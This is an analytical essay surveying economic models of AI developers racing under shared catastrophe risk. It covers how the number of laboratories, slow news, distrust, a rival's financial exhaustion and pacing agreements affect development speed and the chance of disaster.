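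Above the same critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to harm them more than it helps them. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if another firm caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that rivals will race however large the catastrophe is.

Suppose any AGI brings a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, and a rival will certainly build one this year. A firm faces the same 30 percent risk whether it builds first or waits, so only the prize affects its choice. This doesn't change if one of several rivals drops out. Once the last rival has dropped out, though, the firm can avoid the risk by waiting, so the full 30 percent affects its choice too.

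### An estimate of what one exit is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how the number of laboratories affects speed and risk. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research but reduces the laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

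| Competitors | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, going from three laboratories to two lowers the risk of disaster by 22 percentage points, but going from five to four has no effect because the laboratories already spend as much on capability research as the model allows. The United States alone has five large developers, counting SpaceX, so by these figures the failure of one would not slow the others.

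Gan explains the differences by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in the total hazard is enough. Each of three racing laboratories requires 8.3 points, partly because it counts only a third of the danger it creates, but mostly because delay helps its rivals win the prize. A single laboratory would have no rivals and would bear all the danger itself, so it would also require only 0.25 points. The largest gain would therefore come from the last exit, which leaves one laboratory and cuts the risk from 53 to 6 percent, but exhaustion is less likely to cause that exit than any other.

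The result for three laboratories depends on where the danger is assumed to come from. In the main version, the total hazard at a given pace is the same however many laboratories there are. Gan also considers a version in which each laboratory adds a fixed amount of hazard. Its formula implies that losing one of three laboratories lowers the required reduction only from 8.3 to 7.5 points. The two remaining laboratories then slow down only a little, and most of the benefit comes from the third no longer running experiments. The risk still falls to somewhat under 60 percent.

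Voluntary restraint by one laboratory has a similar effect. If one of the three cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57 percent.

The figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusted the strength of competition so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The comparison also leaves out any chips or staff the survivors take over, which would let them finish sooner.

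### When two firms would stop by themselves

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and ask how far two firms will advance a dangerous technology before they stop.

Both firms advance at the same speed, so a firm's level can be measured by its years of development. A firm can stop at any time but can't restart, an assumption Fudenberg and Koh justify by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. After stopping, it still earns money from the technology it has, though less if its rival keeps developing. A disaster that ends both firms' profits forever can happen only while at least one firm is developing. The risk depends only on the frontier, so a follower adds nothing to it.

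Each firm compares the rate at which further development would raise its profits with the hazard rate of a disaster. If development would raise profits at a rate of 30 percent a year and the hazard is 20 percent a year, the firm continues, because the gain and the risk both apply to all its future earnings. It would stop if the hazard were 40 percent. The interest rate doesn't affect this choice, because it reduces the value of the gain and the loss equally.

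A rival that keeps advancing makes the comparison harder, but Fudenberg and Koh show that the frontier always ends up between two limits. The upper limit is the level at which a firm would stop even if its rival stood still. Once both firms have reached that level, if one stops, the other will see this and stop too, because going on isn't worth the risk. Each firm can therefore end the danger by stopping, so neither goes further.

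The lower limit is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything. This limit depends on the assumption that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage by which a firm's own progress raises its profits. Under that assumption, the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

Within these limits, the firms either both stop at the upper one or stop at different levels below it. They can't both plan to stop at the same lower level, because each would do better by letting the other stop and then continuing alone for a while.

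In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's progress enlarges the prize it competes for by 30 percent a year, and a one-year lead gives it about 73 percent of the market. The hazard starts at 20 percent a year and rises by about half every year. The lower limit is then 1.9 years of development and the upper limit is 3.5. In the equilibrium they construct for these values, both firms continue to the upper limit, by which time the chance that a disaster has happened is 78 percent.

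### What a forced stop does to the survivor

None of these race models has a budget that a competitor can use up. Development costs nothing in *Racing to Ruin*, and firms stop only by choice. Armstrong and colleagues leave money out of their model. Gan's laboratories divide their computing power among research, safety and customers, but the total doubles every six months whatever they do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closest by giving firms limited resources, but their results concern how firms divide those resources, not what happens when a firm runs out.

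What exhaustion would do in *Racing to Ruin* is therefore an inference from its assumptions, not one of its results. A firm that runs out of money stops at whatever level it has reached, and its rival then faces a competitor that stands still. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption about percentage gains implies that the lower that level is, the sooner the survivor will want to stop, or at least no later. In their example:

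| Level at which one firm runs out of money | Level at which the survivor stops | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1.9 years | 44% |
| 1 year | 2.3 years | 54% |
| 2 years | 2.8 years | 64% |
| 3 years | 3.3 years | 74% |
| Neither firm runs out | 3.5 years | 78% |

A survivor that is far ahead already has most of the market, so more progress wins it few new customers, but the danger of a disaster keeps growing.

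The effect is smaller with more competitors. If the same example had three firms, the upper limit would be about 3.9 years. If one of them ran out of money after a year, the other two would still drive each other to about 3.5 years, and the chance of disaster would fall only from 85 to 79 percent.

The effect also depends on what happens to the failed firm's products. If they stay on sale, the survivor still has to compete with them. If they disappear, the survivor is in much the same position as a monopolist, and would stop at 1.9 years, or immediately if it had already passed that point. If a buyer takes over the technology and resumes development, the survivor still has an active rival.

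The inference has two weaknesses. In some of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's percentage gain from progress doesn't depend on its rival, so a rival's forced stop wouldn't change when the survivor stops. They also suggest that a firm close behind the leader might add to the hazard. If so, its exit would make development safer for the survivor, which might then continue for longer.

The danger may remain after development ends, for instance because criminals can misuse the finished technology. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm then stops when its percentage gain falls to the increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the interest rate and the hazard itself. If the hazard rises by 4 percentage points a year and the interest rate is 5 percent, a firm facing a 20 percent hazard stops when its gain falls to 16 percent a year. A firm facing a 40 percent hazard continues until its gain falls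 to about 9 percent, because it has less future left to protect. A rival's exhaustion wouldn't remove the danger that had already built up.

### Slow news and distrust

Rivals can easily see a bankruptcy, but a firm that says it has stopped training more capable models may be lying. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that each firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the disaster. If news travels slowly enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and both may race until the disaster happens. If news travels quickly, both eventually stop, but each waits for the other to stop first, as in a war of attrition, so they may go beyond the upper limit. The expected excess is roughly proportional to the average delay.

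To see how distrust adds to this, take their example with a constant hazard of 100 percent a year and an interest rate of 10 percent. A firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent. With an average delay of two years, the possible outcomes are worth these multiples of the firm's current yearly profit:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
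| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and this firm stops when it notices | 5.5 |
| This firm stops now, and the rival stops when it notices | 3.2 |
| Both race until the disaster | 1.2 |
| This firm stops now, and the rival never does | 0.7 |

Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. If each puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent, both firms race until the disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may stop together immediately or race forever. Above 17 percent, stopping first is a better gamble than racing forever, which limits how often two rational firms can fail to stop. If each gives the other a 50 percent chance of being rational, the probability that both race forever is at most about 4 percent.

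These firms need so little trust because racing is extremely dangerous. If the hazard were 60 percent a year, every equilibrium would end in disaster unless each firm thought its rival was at least 38 percent likely to be rational.

Faster news doesn't always make it easier for firms to stop. Suppose the hazard is again 100 percent and each firm gives its rival about an 8 percent chance of being rational. If news takes more than 2.3 years to arrive on average, the firms can still stop together. With shorter delays, each firm is tempted to keep racing to see whether its rival really stops, so stopping together no longer works. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the average delay is below about seven months.

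Even mistaken distrust can do this damage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, although many Americans describe the two countries as already in a race. If the American government wrongly believes that China will never stop, it has the same reason to race as if the belief were true.

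### A firm that can't afford to stop

A competitor close to exhaustion may cause this kind of distrust. Suppose a developer loses money and its investors keep funding it only because it keeps growing. If it stopped developing better models, the investors would leave and it would fail. Its managers may be rational and afraid of a disaster, but to its rivals it looks like the type that never stops.

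With a 60 percent chance of disaster each year, two firms would stop racing in most cases if each thought the other was 50 percent likely to be willing to stop. If both came to depend on growth and that estimate fell to 30 percent, they would race until the disaster. Financial weakness can therefore prolong the danger, and the disaster may happen before that weakness forces a competitor out.

The comparison isn't exact, because a firm with limited money eventually stops. Suppose the hazard is 100 percent and everyone knows that the rival will race until its money runs out in a year. A firm that stops now doesn't reduce the danger during that year, because its rival keeps advancing the frontier. Racing until the rival stops is worth 4.9 times the firm's current yearly profit, compared with 3.1 for stopping at once and 1.2 if the rival's money would never run out. So the firm doesn't need to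 race forever if the rival's deadline is known, provided nobody rescues the rival at the last moment.

### Whether to make a deal or wait

In the same example, an agreement to stop immediately would be worth 10 to the richer firm, about twice as much as waiting a year for its rival to run out of money. The rival also has reasons to agree. Training new models is expensive, so a pause would make its money last longer, and in a disaster it would lose whatever it could still get from a buyer.

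But the richer firm may also gain customers if its rival disappears. If the rival has three months of runway left, waiting is better for the richer firm than an agreement if the rival's exit would raise the richer firm's profits by more than about 21 percent. With a one-year runway, its profits would have to rise to more than 2.2 times what they would otherwise be, and with a two-year runway to almost five times, because the firms would face the danger for longer. A shorter runway therefore makes a deal less attractive to the richer firm at the point when the weaker firm needs it most.

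The weaker firm may also be a poor partner in an agreement to pause. Its investors might see a pause as the end of its growth and leave, and a buyer might not consider itself bound by the firm's promises. The richer firm could offer to cover the weaker firm's costs during the pause, but competition authorities would question why one company was paying another to develop less.

A developer in financial trouble can rush its work without breaking the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the accord, signed on 29 September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Gan points out that it is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast the companies develop AI.

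### When a pause can end

*Racing to Ruin* treats stopping as permanent, but most proposals for AI involve slowing down or pausing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets each firm change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only when the frontier is above the level this knowledge covers, and the hazard may grow with the gap. Development again has no direct cost.

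In the pacing profile, a follower races until it catches up. The leader may race for a while first, but then it pauses or advances only as fast as safety knowledge does. When the firms are level and the frontier is not too far beyond what is safe, both hold back. A profit-seeking leader is willing to give up its lead because in return it gets a rival that will also slow down.

For example, suppose a firm's progress at full speed raises its own profits by 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 percent. Safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the safe level. If the hazard is below 10 percent a year, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between 10 and 20 percent, pacing and constant racing are both equilibria. Above 20 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing isn't.

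Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that hides its best models can build up a lead before its rival reacts. If the hazard in this example is 15 percent and the interest rate is 30 percent, the firms can sustain pacing only if they learn of each other's progress within about three years.

In the model, firms that care less about the future are less likely to pace when the hazard grows with the distance above the safe level. A firm that is short of money and expects to close within a year has little reason to value later profits, so it should behave like a very impatient firm and show less restraint.

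The effect of one firm closing is again an inference. Suppose the hazard is 15 percent and the two firms have been pacing. While both are active, neither gains much by racing, because its rival would race too. Each would earn 40 percent more a year from its own progress but lose 20 percent to its rival's. Once the rival has run out of money, the survivor can keep the whole 40 percent. It would then pace only if the hazard were above 20 percent, so at 15 percent it starts racing.

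This is the opposite of the effect in *Racing to Ruin*, where a rival's forced stop never makes the survivor go further than the upper limit. The survivor there pushes on because of the rival's progress, whereas here it holds back because the rival could start racing again. Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, and the heads of several other American developers supported the idea. But the accord they signed that month doesn't limit speed, so a developer's failure now would remove little restraint of this kind.
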